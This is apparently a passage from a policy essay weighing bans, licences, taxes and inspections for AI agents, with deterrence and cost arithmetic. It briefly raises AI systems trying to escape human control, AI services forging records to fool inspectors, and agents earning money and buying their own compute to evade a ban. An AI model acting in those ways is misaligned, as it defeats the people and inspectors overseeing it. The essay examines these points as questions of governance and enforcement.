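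Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a laboratory had cut its research by half. But if the audit missed 6 per cent of a laboratory's 660,000 H100-equivalents, the hidden chips could run more than 5,000 copies of a large model.

The auditors would also need to be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to have no other significant business with them and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. The Indian experiment with pollution auditors suggests that such conditions help. But independent auditors still need something to measure, and Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet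 has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A ban on agents would avoid part of this problem, because inspectors would only have to show that a firm ran an agent, not that the agent was dangerous.

### Licences and taxes

A licence or tax would make cheating much less attractive than a ban would. Under a ban, the illustrative firm compares illegal agents with the services that remain legal, whereas under a tax it can legally use agents that do the same work. All it can gain by evading the tax is the tax itself, minus the $500,000 it costs to hide.

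If the tax is $1 million a year, the firm gains $500,000 by evading it, and a penalty of $1.75 million deters the firm if the chance of detection is above 22 per cent. On the earlier assumptions, inspections would cost just under $1 billion a year, and the tax would raise $100 billion a year from the 100,000 firms. A tax below $500,000 would need hardly any policing. The firm would go back to services only if the tax exceeded $2.25 million, the extra amount it saves by using agents.

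Inspectors would also find violations easier to prove, because they could check a licence number against a register instead of arguing about whether a program that passes work between two services counts as an agent.

But a licensing system lets the agents keep running. If the main danger is that one of them causes a catastrophe, 100,000 licensed operators may be more dangerous than a few hundred secret ones. The regulator would have to decide which agents were safe enough to license, which requires the measurements that Cotra finds missing. Licensed operators would also lobby against any later ban. Governments could combine the two policies by licensing weaker agents and banning stronger ones, as long as inspectors could tell them apart.

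### Paying firms and countries to comply

If better lawful services cut the firm's gain from $1.75 million to $250,000, inspections would cost $500 million a year instead of $2 billion. Achieving that cut with cash subsidies of $1.5 million to each of the 100,000 firms would cost $150 billion a year, compared with the $1.5 billion saved on inspections. Research into better services could be far cheaper, because every firm can use the results. The research would have to focus on improvements that don't help agents just as much, such as faster ways for people to check and approve work.

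Large economies would want far more compensation for giving up AI agents than the ozone treaty's fund has ever paid out, but paying small ones might be affordable. If agents would have added 1 per cent to output, a country with an output of $50 billion would want about $500 million a year. Rich members could pay several small countries that might otherwise host illegal data centres, though other countries might then threaten to host them in order to be paid. The largest economies would have to settle for their rivals giving up agents too, instead of money.

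Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that rewards members more with access to AI chips than with cash. Members could buy the chips and use them under supervision, while non-members could buy neither chips nor the equipment to make them. This access would be worth more under a ban that left AI services legal, because members would still have many uses for the chips.

### Acting before a market forms

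Today's agents already have a mass market, but governments could still act early against much more capable ones. OpenAI has warned that advanced abilities will spread beyond a few laboratories and that open models will increasingly approach them, so the period when inspectors have only a few developers to watch may be short.

Legislators who acted early would be relying on a forecast and forbidding something whose benefits nobody had seen. If the forecast was wrong, they might never find out. A country that acted alone would also gain little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

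### Surveillance and lost benefits

Even supporters of a strict ban worry about the surveillance it would require. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They also say that governments should not monitor home computers, but a ban on agents might push governments to do so, since capable models already run on laptops.

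Checking what people do with rented models would be even more intrusive. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies would keep transcripts of their customers' requests, except for customers promised that nothing is stored. Under an agent ban, that exception would be an obvious way to avoid detection, but removing it would expose the confidential work of hospitals, law firms and newspapers.

But the largest cost would be the loss of the work that agents do. The 100,000 firms would give up $225 billion a year in extra savings, more than 100 times the $2 billion spent on inspecting them. Worldwide, the loss would be $1 trillion a year, based on the earlier estimate of 1 per cent of output.

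Whether the ban is worth that price depends mainly on the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or ten years of world output. The ban would then break even if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about half a percentage point a year, so the ban would have to remove a fifth of the risk to break even. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller would find the ban far too expensive even if it worked perfectly. Many people would also refuse to put a price on extinction.

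### AI services as inspectors

AI services that remain legal under the ban could take over much of the routine enforcement work, such as comparing chip sales with declared chips, searching satellite images for undeclared data centres and checking a firm's computer logs for long chains of requests. Dean and Larsen already propose using AI to help sort a laboratory's computing jobs. If these services cut the cost of an inspection from $20,000 to $2,000, inspecting every firm four times a year would cost $800 million instead of $8 billion.

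Cheaper inspections would not necessarily detect more violations. Four inspections with a 50 per cent chance of detection each reach 94 per cent together only if their chances are independent. If the same AI service checks the same logs four times, it will probably miss the same things each time, and the combined chance may stay close to 50 per cent. Enforcers would need different services, different kinds of evidence and some visits in person. Firms could also use AI services to produce convincing false records, so enforcers would have to spend part of the saving on checking that records were genuine.

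Unlike cocaine or ivory, AI agents could help people evade a ban on them. Agents might one day earn money and buy their own computing power, a possibility that OpenAI's head of strategic futures has raised, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Investigators would probably ask for their own agents, which could follow leads for weeks without a person approving each step. Exempting investigators would give the police and intelligence services the most capable agents, and other countries would want to inspect those agents too.
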